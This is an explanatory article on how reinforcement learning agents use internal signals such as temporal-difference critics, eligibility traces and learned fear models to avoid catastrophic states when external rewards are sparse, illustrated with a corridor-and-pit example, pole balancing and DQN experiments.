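# How reinforcement learning agents use internal evaluation signals to avoid harm when external rewards are sparse

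## Reinforcement learning and the problem of danger under sparse rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play backgammon and Go, and simulated robots to walk.

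Trial and error is a poor way to learn about danger, because an agent discovers that an action is harmful only by trying it and seeing its reward drop. In many tasks the designer gives a reward only when the whole task is done, so nearly every step gets zero reward, whether it was safe or fatal. An agent in such a task can walk off the same ledge dozens of times without changing its behaviour. Researchers have therefore tried giving agents internal evaluation signals computed from their predictions, their memory or the condition of their bodies. Examples include learned fear scores, estimates of the probability of failure, artificial pain, curiosity, and reward functions shaped by simulated evolution. How well these signals can replace the missing reward depends on why it is missing.

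### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or the current picture from a camera, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns the external reward, the number that the environment or the designer gives the agent for doing its task. The agent's policy is the probability it assigns to each action in each state. Tasks often divide into episodes, each running from a starting state to a terminal state, after which the agent starts again.

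The agent tries to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its original value. At γ = 1, there is no discounting. Because the agent cannot observe future rewards in advance, it uses a value function V to estimate the total future reward from each state.

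Many agents learn V with a technique that Sutton (1988) introduced in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. Earlier methods waited for the final outcome and compared each prediction with it. Sutton's compares each prediction with the next one, so the agent can learn at every step. The comparison yields the temporal-difference error:

δ = R + γV(new state) − V(old state)

The error is positive when the step went better than the agent predicted and negative when it went worse. The agent then adds a small fraction α of the error to V(old state). A terminal state has value 0 by convention, because no reward can follow it. The critic is the part of the agent that learns V and uses it to evaluate each step. In many designs, the rest of the agent uses the same error to adjust its policy, so an error of zero changes neither V nor the policy.

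A state's value is an average over possible returns, so it can hide the risk of a large loss. In an exercise from *Worksheet C2M2* (2020), a university course sheet, the only action available in a certain state gives a reward of +1000 half the time and −1000 the other half. The correct value of that state is 0, the same as for a state in which nothing ever happens. A critic that has learned both values perfectly therefore rates the two states equally.

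The agent also has to explore, because if it always took the action it currently rates highest, it would never learn about the others. One common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability. Another, R-max, treats every untried action as if it were highly rewarding. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that neither method is designed to avoid danger. It adds that more sophisticated exploration might be worse, since an agent that sticks to a bad plan can do more harm than one that occasionally acts at random.

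Random exploration works well enough when rewards are dense, arriving after almost every action, but it fails when they are sparse, meaning that the external reward is zero on almost every step. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the standard illustration. The player must move between rooms and scores only on picking up an object or reaching an exit. According to the survey, such environments are almost impossible for random exploration because the agent has no local indication of how to improve. A designer can add intermediate rewards by hand, but this takes expertise and often goes wrong. In a navigation task, rewarding true progress towards the goal requires already knowing the shortest path, which is the solution to the task.

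### What makes a signal internal

In reinforcement learning, a reward can be called external even if it comes from inside the agent's body, as with a robot's battery gauge or pleasure in an animal's brain. Theorists usually treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. They also place the calculation of reward there, because it defines the task.

An internal evaluation signal is a number that the agent computes from its own predictions, memory or bodily state to rate a state or an action as good or bad. The value function and the temporal-difference error are both examples, although they miss whatever is missing from the reward they learn from. An internal signal becomes an intrinsic reward when the agent adds it to the external reward or uses it in place of that reward. Other internal signals never enter the reward. For example, an agent might use an estimate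 of danger only to rule out certain actions.

Researchers define "intrinsic" reward differently. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) counts a reward as intrinsic if the agent's internal model produces it when some internal condition holds. Aubret and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating only if its interest comes from comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean. They also warn against confusing this with where a reward is located, because "intrinsic" concerns why the agent acts. Curiosity meets the stricter definition, but a penalty for states that resemble a known danger probably does not, because it relies on the agent treating some observations as bad. The looser definition is more convenient for discussing harm avoidance.

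### A corridor with a pit

A corridor of cells numbered 0 to 100 illustrates the problem. Cell 0 is a pit and cell 100 is the goal. The agent starts at cell 2, moves one cell left or right at each step, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Every other step gives a reward of 0, including the step into the pit. The episode ends at either the pit or the goal. There is no discounting, and the agent's value estimates all start at 0.

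When every value is equal, the agent has no reason to prefer one direction, so it follows a random walk, moving from cell k to k − 1 or k + 1 with equal probability. The probability p(k) that it reaches the goal before the pit from cell k is therefore the average of p(k − 1) and p(k + 1). This means p(k) is linear in k, and since p(0) = 0 and p(100) = 1, p(k) = k/100. Starting from cell 2, the agent succeeds in 2% of episodes and falls an average of 0.98/0.02 = 49 times before its first success.

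That is an average, and about 13% of learners would still have no success after a hundred episodes. Episodes also vary widely in length. Half of them end in the pit within eight steps, but failed episodes last 132 steps on average because in a few of them the agent wanders a long way before coming back and falling in. Successful episodes last 3,332 steps on average. Up to and including the first success, the agent takes an average of 9,800 steps, and only the last one is rewarded.

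When the agent steps from cell 1 into the pit, it receives a reward of 0 and reaches a terminal state of value 0. Cell 1 also has a value of 0, so the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for a harmless step in the middle of the corridor. Until the agent first reaches the goal, its values stay at 0 no matter how many times it falls. Even the first success changes little. The step from cell 99 to the goal produces an error of 1, which raises the value of cell 99 to 0.1 when α = 0.1. The other cells stay at 0, so in the next episode the agent again chooses its direction from cell 2 at random.

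This depends on the starting values. *Worksheet C2M2* reproduces a textbook example with five cells in a row, where the values start at 0.5 and the reward is 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left. A walker that leaves on the left produces an error of −0.5, which with α = 0.1 lowers the leftmost cell's value from 0.5 to 0.45. If the corridor's values started at 0.5, early falls would likewise lower the value of cell 1.

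This helps, but less than it seems to, because the agent has learned only that the episode ended without the reward it had predicted. A harmless exit with no reward would have produced the same prediction error as the pit. High starting values also make every unvisited cell look attractive, including dangerous ones.

The small penalty per step that designers often add to make an agent hurry can even make walking into the pit the best policy. If the penalty is c, walking straight to the goal takes 98 steps and earns 1 − 98c, while walking straight into the pit takes two steps and earns −2c. Walking into the pit therefore has the highest return once c exceeds 1/96, or about 0.0104.

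### Terminal, irreversible and costly regions

The pit is one example of a harmful region, which is a set of states that end the agent's life, that the agent cannot undo, or that have consequences the designer wants it to avoid. These three kinds of states affect later rewards differently, so an agent could learn different things from them.

A terminal region is a set of states that end the episode, and the usual examples in robotics are falls and collisions. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies twelve simulated navigation and walking tasks in which a robot that falls over or enters a hazard loses the rest of its episode. The simulated robot then restarts undamaged, but a real one may not. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) observes that the standard guarantees for learning by trial and error assume that the environment resets after each episode, that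 the agent can get from any state to any other, or that rewards are bounded so that no single mistake loses too much. Under any of these assumptions, an agent can try everything and make up its losses later, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash.

In an irreversible region, the agent survives but cannot get back out. If the pit were a smooth-walled hole, the walker would stay alive at the bottom until the episode ended after a thousand steps. Each step there would give a reward of 0 and produce an error of 0, just like walking around in the middle of the corridor. An agent may also damage its surroundings without being harmed itself. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over and break the vase,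 and still receive its full reward.

Some regions harm the agent but let it leave. If cell 1 scratches the walker's casing, for example, the walker can pass through it twenty times and still earn the full reward of 1 at the goal. Designers often handle such harm with a constraint, a separate running total of harm that the agent must keep under some limit while it pursues the reward. Liaw and Plaut contrast this with a second approach, which keeps reward as the only objective and represents disaster either as a reward with no lower bound or as a trap that leaves the agent earning little from then on. A limit above zero makes sense for scratches, but the only sensible limit for deaths is zero or very close to it. With a limit of zero, the agent cannot learn by incurring the harm.

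A catastrophe is an event the agent should never or almost never cause, and it can belong to any of these regions. A crash ends the episode, a spilled chemical may be impossible to clean up, and a robot that injures a bystander may continue its task unaffected.

### Rare reward, rare failure and silent harm

Researchers call feedback "sparse" in at least three situations, which are easily confused but require different remedies.

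Suppose first that success is rare but the agent receives a signal whenever it fails. In the same corridor, falling into the pit now triggers a failure signal, a one-bit report that a catastrophe has just happened. The agent receives an average of 49 of these reports before its first success, so it has plenty of data about danger but lacks data about the goal. Li and colleagues study this setting with robots that must reach a commanded position and receive a single bit when they fall or collide.

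Li and colleagues show how an agent in this position can learn to be reckless. They examine contrastive reinforcement learning, which gets round sparse rewards by relabelling a state the agent happened to reach later in a run as its goal. The method samples those later states with probabilities that shrink by a factor of γ per step. If the robot crashes after L more steps, only a share 1 − γᴸ of the sampling weight falls before the crash. The usual method ignores the missing share and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

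These experiments use γ = 0.99, so a run with ten steps left keeps less than a tenth of its weight, while a run with five hundred left keeps more than 99%. Giving both full weight exaggerates the short run about tenfold. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting error is always an overestimate. Early in training, when most of the stored runs end in a crash, the agent ends up practising the behaviour that leads to crashes. Consistent with this, some of their robots reached the goal and immediately fell over, and a four-legged one arrived so fast that it overshot and hit a wall.

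The learner had access to the failure bit throughout but used it poorly. However, the reasoning depends on failure ending the run early. If a region scratches the robot but lets it keep walking, no future states are lost, so an agent that judges danger by how many future states remain would not treat the region as dangerous.

Failures may also be rare. A walker that starts at cell 98 and moves at random falls in 2% of episodes, so it succeeds 49 times on average before its first fall. A learning agent will fall even less often, because its early successes raise the values near the goal and it soon stops moving at random. It learns to reach the goal without learning anything about the pit. If it later started at cell 2, it would have no reason to prefer one direction to the other.

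An agent that avoids harm gathers little of the evidence it needs to keep avoiding it, and a neural network may even forget the catastrophes it has already experienced. A long record without accidents is also limited evidence of safety. If an agent completes 3,000 episodes without an accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that accidents happen less often than about once in a thousand episodes.

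Some harm produces no signal at all, as in the original corridor. Sanchez and colleagues study this in Sidewalk, a simulated street where the agent sees only the view in front of it and must walk to a goal without stepping into the road. Stepping into the road ends the episode and gives no reward. They trained an agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for improving a policy) over five runs and 1,000 episodes, and it never reached the goal. Its episodes averaged 115 steps out of a possible 150, which means many ended early. Methods that start from a known optimal policy average a reward of about 0.77, so the task is achievable.

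Sanchez and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing information about the road, and acknowledge that PPO also explores poorly. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because an agent that never reaches the goal receives only zero rewards, whatever happens in the road.

Even without a penalty, stepping into the road may give the agent a signal, because a learning program can usually detect that an episode has ended. Li and colleagues use this event as their failure signal. But episodes end for several reasons. In Sidewalk, the agent may have stepped into the road, reached the goal or run out of time. Li and colleagues count a run that reaches the time limit as survival, which they can do only because their program has access to the reason each run stopped. A designer who gives the learning program the cause of each ending can therefore turn a hazard that carries no penalty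 into a clear failure signal with little extra work.

The vase problem has no such fix. The designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be many kinds of "vase", such as shorting an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and conclude that listing and penalising every disruption may not be feasible. They make the same point about safety overrides. A programmer can tell a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, and this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the programmer knows all of them. A system that runs a power grid has far more ways to fail. In such cases, someone or something has to recognise the harm before any algorithm can learn from it.

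### Blame and the price of a lesson

If the designer does know about the pit and sets a reward of −1 for falling in, the fall no longer gives the same zero reward as an ordinary step, and the first fall produces an error of −1. The agent still has to work out which of its actions caused the fall. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, and sparse feedback makes it harder. When a reward or penalty arrives only at the end of a long episode, it is difficult to tell which actions led to it.

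The problem is worse if the walker starts at cell 50 and the floor slopes from cell 10 down to the pit, so steeply that a walker who enters cell 10 slides all the way. The mistake is then the step from cell 11 to cell 10. Yet the first fall changes only the value of cell 1, because when the walker slid through the other cells, the next cell in line still had a value of 0. With α = 0.1, cell 1 drops to −0.1. The second fall lowers cell 2 to −0.01, and the third lowers cell 3 to −0.001. Cell 10 first becomes negative on the tenth fall, when its value drops to negative one ten-billionth. The value of cell 11, where the walker could still have avoided the fall, cannot become negative before the eleventh. By then, the cells with the most negative values are ones where no action would have helped.

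The eleven falls illustrate the last and most stubborn difficulty, which is that the agent learns about harm by suffering it. In a simulator this uses only computing time, which is why much robot training takes place there. Amodei and colleagues recommend doing as much exploration as possible in simulators, but they doubt that it can ever be enough, because simulators can't capture many complex situations. Where real traps exist, sufficiently thorough exploration provably ends in the agent's destruction or incapacity.

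Even a cleverer algorithm can't learn which actions are catastrophic without trying any of them, unless it has some other source of information. Liaw and Plaut describe what they and others call the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which an agent must guess between two actions, one with unboundedly good consequences and one with unboundedly bad ones, because it has no clue which is which.

They also prove a more careful version. In their model, an agent faces a situation in each of T rounds and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The policy works well in familiar situations, but its reward can fall by up to L for each unit of distance from them. Suppose every situation lies at distance T from anything familiar, and there are two possible worlds. In the good world, the reward for committing is always 1. In the bad world, it is 1 − LT, which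 is disastrous when T is large. The agent can't learn which world it is in by abstaining. If it never commits, it misses a total reward of T in the good world, but if it commits even once, it loses LT − 1 in the bad world. Whatever it does, its expected loss grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two worlds, so its average loss per round never shrinks towards zero.

This is a worst case, constructed so that experience in familiar territory gives no information about unfamiliar territory. Real dangers are rarely so well hidden. Liaw and Plaut also obtain a positive result for situations drawn from a fixed distribution, with an agent that experiments only close to what it knows and avoids regions where the evidence already shows harm. This result depends on the assumption that similar situations have similar consequences. Amodei and colleagues make the point informally by asking whether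 someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Answering takes very little prior knowledge, but the corridor agent has none, not even the idea that cell 2 is close to cell 1. Sanchez and colleagues point to other people's experience as another source of knowledge. For example, a child can learn from a parent's warning that a stove is hot, without touching it.

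To protect the corridor agent, an internal signal would therefore have to assign lower values to cells 1 and 2 than to cell 50 while the external reward in all three is still zero. It would have to do this early enough for the agent to turn round before it falls. It would also have to work after very few falls or none, so the agent must get the information from somewhere other than its own accidents. But the signal must not be so strong that the agent avoids falling by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever and never reaches the goal.

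## The critic: spreading a rare failure signal back over earlier states

The critic's prediction is the oldest internal evaluation signal in reinforcement learning. As Sutton notes, Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program corrected its score for each position by comparing it with the score of the next. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) used the idea to avoid failure. Its program had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its only feedback was a signal that it had failed.

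### The pole and the boxes

A hinge joins the foot of the pole to the cart, which runs along a short track. At every step, the program pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. A trial ends when the pole tips past a set angle or the cart hits an end of the track. The program then receives a reward of −1, and 0 at every other step. There is no goal to reach, so the best it can do is put off failure as long as possible.

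The program observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Barto, Sutton and Anderson divided the range of each measurement into a few intervals, as Michie and Chambers had done in BOXES, an earlier pole-balancing program. This gives 162 combinations, or boxes. The program treats all the states in a box as the same state and has to learn which way to push the cart in each box.

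BOXES spread the failure signal back over earlier states without a critic. Each box held a direction and a record of how long the pole had stayed up after the program entered that box. When a trial failed, the program tried the opposite direction in the boxes it had used, and later kept whichever direction had kept the pole up longer. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, point out that BOXES learns only when it fails, so it learns more slowly as it improves.

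### Two elements and one error

The 1983 system has two parts. The associative search element chooses the pushes, and the adaptive critic element turns the rare failure signal into an evaluation of every step. Researchers now call them the actor and the critic.

For each box i, the critic stores a value Vᵢ and the actor stores a weight wᵢ, both starting at 0. When the system is in box i, the actor adds a little random noise to wᵢ and pushes right if the sum is zero or more, and left otherwise. While the weights are small, the noise determines most pushes, which is how the system explores.

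After each push, the critic computes the temporal-difference error δ from the external reward R and the values of the old and new boxes, treating failure as a terminal state. The actor learns only from δ. Without the critic, the actor would have only R to learn from and, like BOXES, would learn nothing between failures.

A push several steps before the failure may have caused it, so both parts keep a fading record of where the system has recently been. These records are called eligibility traces. The critic's trace cᵢ depends only on which boxes the system visited, while the actor's trace eᵢ also records the direction of the push:

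cᵢ ← λcᵢ + (1 − λ)xᵢ

eᵢ ← μeᵢ + (1 − μ)yxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 for the box where the system has just acted and 0 for the others, and y is +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. The constants λ and μ lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly the traces fade. With λ = 0.8, one visit gives a box a trace of 0.2, which shrinks to about 0.02 after ten more steps.

The system then applies the same error to every box in proportion to its trace, with α and β as the two learning rates:

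Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αδcᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + βδeᵢ

Suppose the system pushes right and the pole falls. The error is negative and the trace eᵢ is positive, so wᵢ goes down and the actor becomes more likely to push left in that box. After each failure, the system clears the traces and stands the pole up again, but it keeps V and w, which hold everything it has learned.

The critic corrects each prediction using the one that follows it. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, compares this to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". The later prediction is slightly better because it comes with one more observed reward. In this task nearly all rewards are 0, so the information enters at the moment of failure and spreads back to earlier states.

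### Two falls into the pit

The corridor from the previous section shows how the failure signal spreads. Stepping from cell 1 into the pit at cell 0 now gives a reward of −1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and all values start at 0. The walker starts at cell 5 and happens to walk straight into the pit every time. The example first runs without traces, so each error changes only the value of the cell the walker has just left.

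On the first fall, the steps from cell 5 to cell 1 all produce errors of 0. The step into the pit produces an error of −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, which sets the value of cell 1 to −0.5. On the second fall, the step from cell 2 to cell 1 produces an error of 0 + (−0.5) − 0 = −0.5, so the value of cell 2 drops to −0.25. The step into the pit then produces an error of −1 + 0 − (−0.5) = −0.5, and the value of cell 1 drops to −0.75.

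The critic now evaluates steps that bring no external reward. If the walker moves from cell 2 to cell 1 on its third trip, the error is −0.75 − (−0.25) = −0.5. The actor receives half the punishment of a first fall while the walker can still turn back. If the walker returns to cell 2, which is now valued at −0.5, the error is positive, so the actor also becomes more likely to retreat from cell 1 in future. Psychologists have used this kind of reward for escape to explain avoidance in animals.

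Without traces, though, the warning moves back by only one cell per fall. Cell 5 keeps a value of 0 until the fifth fall, when it drops to −0.03. With traces, the first fall lowers the value of all five cells. Suppose a cell's trace is 1 when the walker leaves it and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each later step. (The factor 1 − λ in the 1983 rule only rescales the learning rate, so we omit it here.) When the walker falls, the traces of cells 1 to 5 are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and 0.4096. Multiplying each by the learning rate and the error of −1 gives the bottom row of the table.

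| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces, after 1 fall | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No traces, after 2 falls | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No traces, after 5 falls | −0.97 | −0.81 | −0.50 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| With traces, after 1 fall | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.20 |

The gain is larger when the fatal mistake comes long before the fall. In the sloping corridor, the value of cell 11, the last place to turn back, stayed at 0 through the first ten falls. With the same learning rate of 0.1 and a trace factor of 0.8, the first fall lowers that value to about −0.01.

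However, traces assign blame by how recently the walker visited a cell, whether or not that cell contributed to the failure. The cells at the bottom of the slope still get most of the blame. If the walker had wandered harmlessly between cells 12 and 13 just before the slope, those cells would get some of the blame too.

### What "close to failure" means

*Training and Tracking in Robotics* (Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, 1985) returned to the pole-balancing problem. It describes a system that identifies certain regions as being in some sense "close" to failure and tries to avoid them as well as failure itself. The paper calls the critic's output an internal evaluation signal and explains why a pole-balancer needs one. When the only feedback is whether the system has failed, every state short of failure scores the same, so the learner cannot tell whether it is approaching failure. Minsky and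 Selfridge had earlier named this difficulty the "mesa phenomenon". The critic addresses it by giving lower values to states that it predicts are closer to failure.

The equations measure closeness to failure in time steps. If the system is going to fail on the k-th step from now, the correct value of its present state is −γᵏ⁻¹. At γ = 0.95, a failure ten steps away gives a value of −0.63, and one a hundred steps away gives −0.006. A pole that leans only slightly but is swinging fast towards the ground may therefore be closer to failure than one that leans further but is swinging back.

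Discounting is essential to the critic. A pole-balancer that is still learning will eventually drop the pole, wherever it starts. With γ = 1, the correct value of every box would therefore be −1, and the critic's values would not distinguish a steady pole from a falling one.

### Results with and without the critic

Politis and Licata report that when Barto and his associates simulated BOXES, it balanced the pole for an average of 4,000 steps after about 100 trials. The system with a critic lasted for more than 60,000 steps before the end of its hundredth trial. The critic may not account for all of this difference, because BOXES also chose its pushes by a different rule. Switching off the critic in the 1983 system would isolate its effect.

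An independent replication gives some reassurance. Politis and Licata, at a radar laboratory in Michigan, wrote their own version of the program, which passed 10,000 steps without a failure on its 28th trial. Runs with other random seeds gave similar results. They also found an error in the original code. After they corrected it, the pole reached its limit within a single step and the system could not learn, so they lengthened the pole from 0.25 to 10 metres. The method evidently works without the error, but the longer pole makes the task easier because it falls about six times more slowly.

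They also varied how often the system observed the pole. With observations every 0.025 or 0.05 seconds, it passed 10,000 steps by about the thirtieth trial. At 0.15 seconds it learned very slowly, and at 0.2 seconds it did not learn. This is probably partly because a pole can cross the whole region close to failure between two observations, so the critic may not help even if it rates that region correctly.

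Politis and Licata argue that the best measure of learning is the total time it takes, because a system with few failures may have spent much longer on each trial. Selfridge and colleagues count failures instead, which is more useful when failures do damage. Their standard system failed about 70 times before it could balance the pole for 10,000 steps, which is a little over three minutes of simulated time.

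The order of training could greatly change the number of failures. Learning on a two-metre track from scratch took more than 250 failures on average. When the system learned first on a track of 4.8 metres and then on tracks of 4, 3 and 2 metres, it failed 64, 4, 9 and 5 times, for a total of 82. Starting with a long pole before switching to a shorter one also reduced failures, from 119 to 73.

Training with a light pole first gave no overall saving when the second pole was ten times heavier. The system failed 68 times with the light pole and 20 more with the heavy one, compared with 86 when it trained on the heavy pole alone. A designer might still prefer to start with the light pole if it represents a cheap simulation and the heavy one an expensive machine, because failures on the machine would fall from 86 to 20.

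In a final experiment, Selfridge and colleagues penalized the system for entering part of the safe region. Every step on which the pole stood within one degree of vertical, where a balanced pole would normally be, incurred a tenth of the failure penalty. The system found another way to balance, and the time it spent in that zone fell from 22% to 8%. A higher penalty reduced the time further, but the system then failed more often. The critic adds up every penalty it receives, so repeated small penalties can outweigh the penalty for a single failure, and hitting the end of the track had become relatively attractive.

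### From boxes to modern actor-critic methods

A table of boxes cannot generalise, so if the pole falls from one box, the neighbouring box keeps its old value unless the system passed through it on the way. Charles Anderson, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, addressed this in his doctoral work by replacing the table with multilayer neural networks. One network learned the values and another the actions, and he applied them to the pole and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

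Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, show that the rule needs little change when the critic is a neural network. The system adjusts each weight by αδ times the rate at which the output V changes with that weight. In a table, this rate is 1 for the current box and 0 for all the others, which gives back the simple rule without traces. In a network with several layers, backpropagation computes the rate. One fall then also lowers the value of states that the network represents in a similar way, including states the agent has never visited. This helps only if those states really are dangerous.

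Even with neural networks, an agent facing a complex problem still needs considerable experience to carry a delayed reward back through the states that led to it, according to Anderson's research page at Colorado State University. In a 2015 paper, he and two co-authors found that a network needed less time to solve reinforcement learning problems after they had trained it to predict how the state would change. This training could be useful where failures are harmful, because an agent can learn how its surroundings change without receiving any reward or penalty.

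In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) recalls his surprise at discovering that moving a prediction towards a later one is also the basic operation of dynamic programming, a family of methods from the 1950s for planning a sequence of decisions. Dynamic programming usually works backwards from the end of the sequence and needs a full model of the problem. A critic reaches a similar result by going through the sequence forwards many times. Neuroscientists later found that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons behave much like the temporal-difference error, which made the architecture a leading model of reward learning in the brain.

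That theory allowed researchers to analyse the actor and critic together. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis study a critic that learns by temporal differences and an actor that follows an approximate gradient, the direction in which small changes to its policy would most improve the return. The actor learns more slowly than the critic, so the critic can keep up with changes in the policy. Many current algorithms, including most versions of PPO, also use an actor and a critic, but their critics usually predict the whole task reward.

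In *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture* (2020), Barto, Sutton and Anderson write that the main contributions of their earlier paper have eclipsed some of its other noteworthy aspects. A critic that predicts only failure is useful on its own. If failure gives a reward of −1, everything else gives 0 and there is no discounting, then −V is the probability that the agent will eventually fail. Later safety critics estimate a probability of this kind.

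### Where the critic gives no warning

Before the first failure, every reward and every prediction is 0, so every error is 0 too. The critic can spread a failure signal very efficiently, but only after a failure has occurred. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, moved the 1983 system from simulation to a real pendulum. It improved with practice by receiving a penalty each time the pendulum fell. A pendulum can survive dozens of falls, which is one reason it makes a good test problem.

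Starting every box at a value of 0 makes the problem worse. When the only possible rewards are 0 and −1, no state can have a correct value above 0, so a value of 0 means perfect safety. By the time Politis and Licata's system could balance the pole for 10,000 steps, it had visited only 78 of the 162 boxes. The critic still rated the other 84 as perfectly safe, although many of them were presumably close to failure. This did no harm while the pole stayed within its usual cycle of boxes, but a gust of wind could have pushed it into a box where the actor had learned nothing.

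The critic's values also depend on how the agent currently behaves. Barto (1995) explains the method by assuming a fixed policy, but in practice the policy keeps changing and the critic has to track it. In the corridor with a failure signal and no discounting, the correct value of cell 2 is −0.98 for a walker that moves at random, because it falls 98% of the time. The correct value is 0 for a walker that always moves right, even though the pit is just as near.

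A careful agent can therefore unlearn its warning of danger. After the second fall, cell 1 has a value of −0.75 and cell 2 a value of −0.25. If the walker then steps from cell 1 back to cell 2, the error is +0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of cell 1 rises to −0.5. Each escape raises the critic's estimate for the edge. The higher estimate is correct as long as the walker keeps turning back, but if its policy later changes, or if it sometimes explores at random, the critic will underestimate the danger until the walker falls again.

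Finally, the critic can't detect harm that has no effect on the reward. The pole-balancer's reward did not discourage it from entering the near-vertical zone until Selfridge and colleagues added a penalty for doing so. In the original corridor and in Sidewalk, where harm gives a reward of 0, traces make no difference because the error they spread is 0.

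## Fear models: penalising states that came before past catastrophes

A critic that stores its values in a table can forget that a state is dangerous only if the agent visits that state again and escapes, but a neural network critic can forget without another visit, because all states share the same weights and every update changes them. Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) studied this kind of forgetting in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* and proposed a remedy, which they revised in 2018. Their agent records the states that came before its past catastrophes and trains a separate classifier, the fear model, on them. The fear model estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a few steps, and the agent treats this estimate as a penalty.

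### How an agent forgets a catastrophe

The agent in question is a deep Q-network, or DQN, a type of program that became famous for learning Atari games. Its neural network estimates a value Q for each action in each state, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, apart from occasional ε-greedy exploration. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. For each sampled step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards a target:

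y = R + γ max Q(new state, a)

The maximum is over all the actions a available in the new state.

While the agent falls often, the buffer contains many falls and the network learns to avoid them. After that, nearly every new experience is safe, and the old falls become a tiny share of the training data. With so few falls to correct them, the network's estimates near the edge drift until a fatal action has the highest value, the agent takes it, and the cycle begins again. Lipton and colleagues point out that storing every experience forever doesn't solve this, because the falls still shrink to a negligible fraction of the total.

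Adventure Seeker is a very simple game designed to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1, starting between 0.25 and 0.75. Each move takes the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus a random slip with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step is s, so it increases as the player climbs to the right. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the episode ends with no further reward.

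The best policy is to move left above a certain height and right below it. A player who turns back at 0.97 falls only if the slip exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about once in 30,000 tries. At 0.99, the chance of falling is about one in 44. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal turning point, but as training continued, it kept switching between this policy and one that always moved right, and its rate of falls settled at a constant level.

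Q-learning with neural networks can oscillate for other reasons, so this alone doesn't prove that the agent forgot. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested for forgetting more directly in the video game *Pong*. They defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. A separate program blocked every attempt, and the agent was penalised for each one. Once the agent had mastered the game, they counted how often it still tried.

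| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses actions at random according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The figures are attempts per episode. Removing the randomness did not reduce the attempts while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning reduced them in both rows. During training, the probability the network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. This is good evidence that the updates were making the network forget to avoid such actions.

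In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues let the *Pong* agent enter the forbidden zone but raised the penalty for each catastrophe above the total reward it could get in a whole game. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing them at a low, steady rate.

### Two lists and a classifier

Intrinsic fear, a method from Lipton and colleagues, requires a failure signal. When a catastrophe ends an episode, the agent adds the last k states to a list of danger states and all earlier ones to a list of safe states, where k is called the fear radius. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, every state in it goes on the danger list.

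After each step, the agent trains the fear model on a small batch of examples. Half come from the danger list, with the label 1, and half from the safe list, with the label 0. The fear model's output d(s) is a score between 0 and 1 for the state s. The DQN then trains towards a lower target:

y = R + γ max Q(new state, a) − λd(new state)

Here λ is the penalty weight. If the new state is the catastrophe itself, the target is R − λ.

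Because the fear model trains equally on the two lists, half of its examples come from states that preceded a catastrophe, however rare catastrophes have become. This protects it from forgetting which states are dangerous. The DQN may still forget, but when its policy drifts back towards a catastrophe, the penalty starts several steps beforehand, and the agent can relearn to avoid the danger at that point. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent who scolds a child for running around with a knife, so that the child learns without stabbing anyone.

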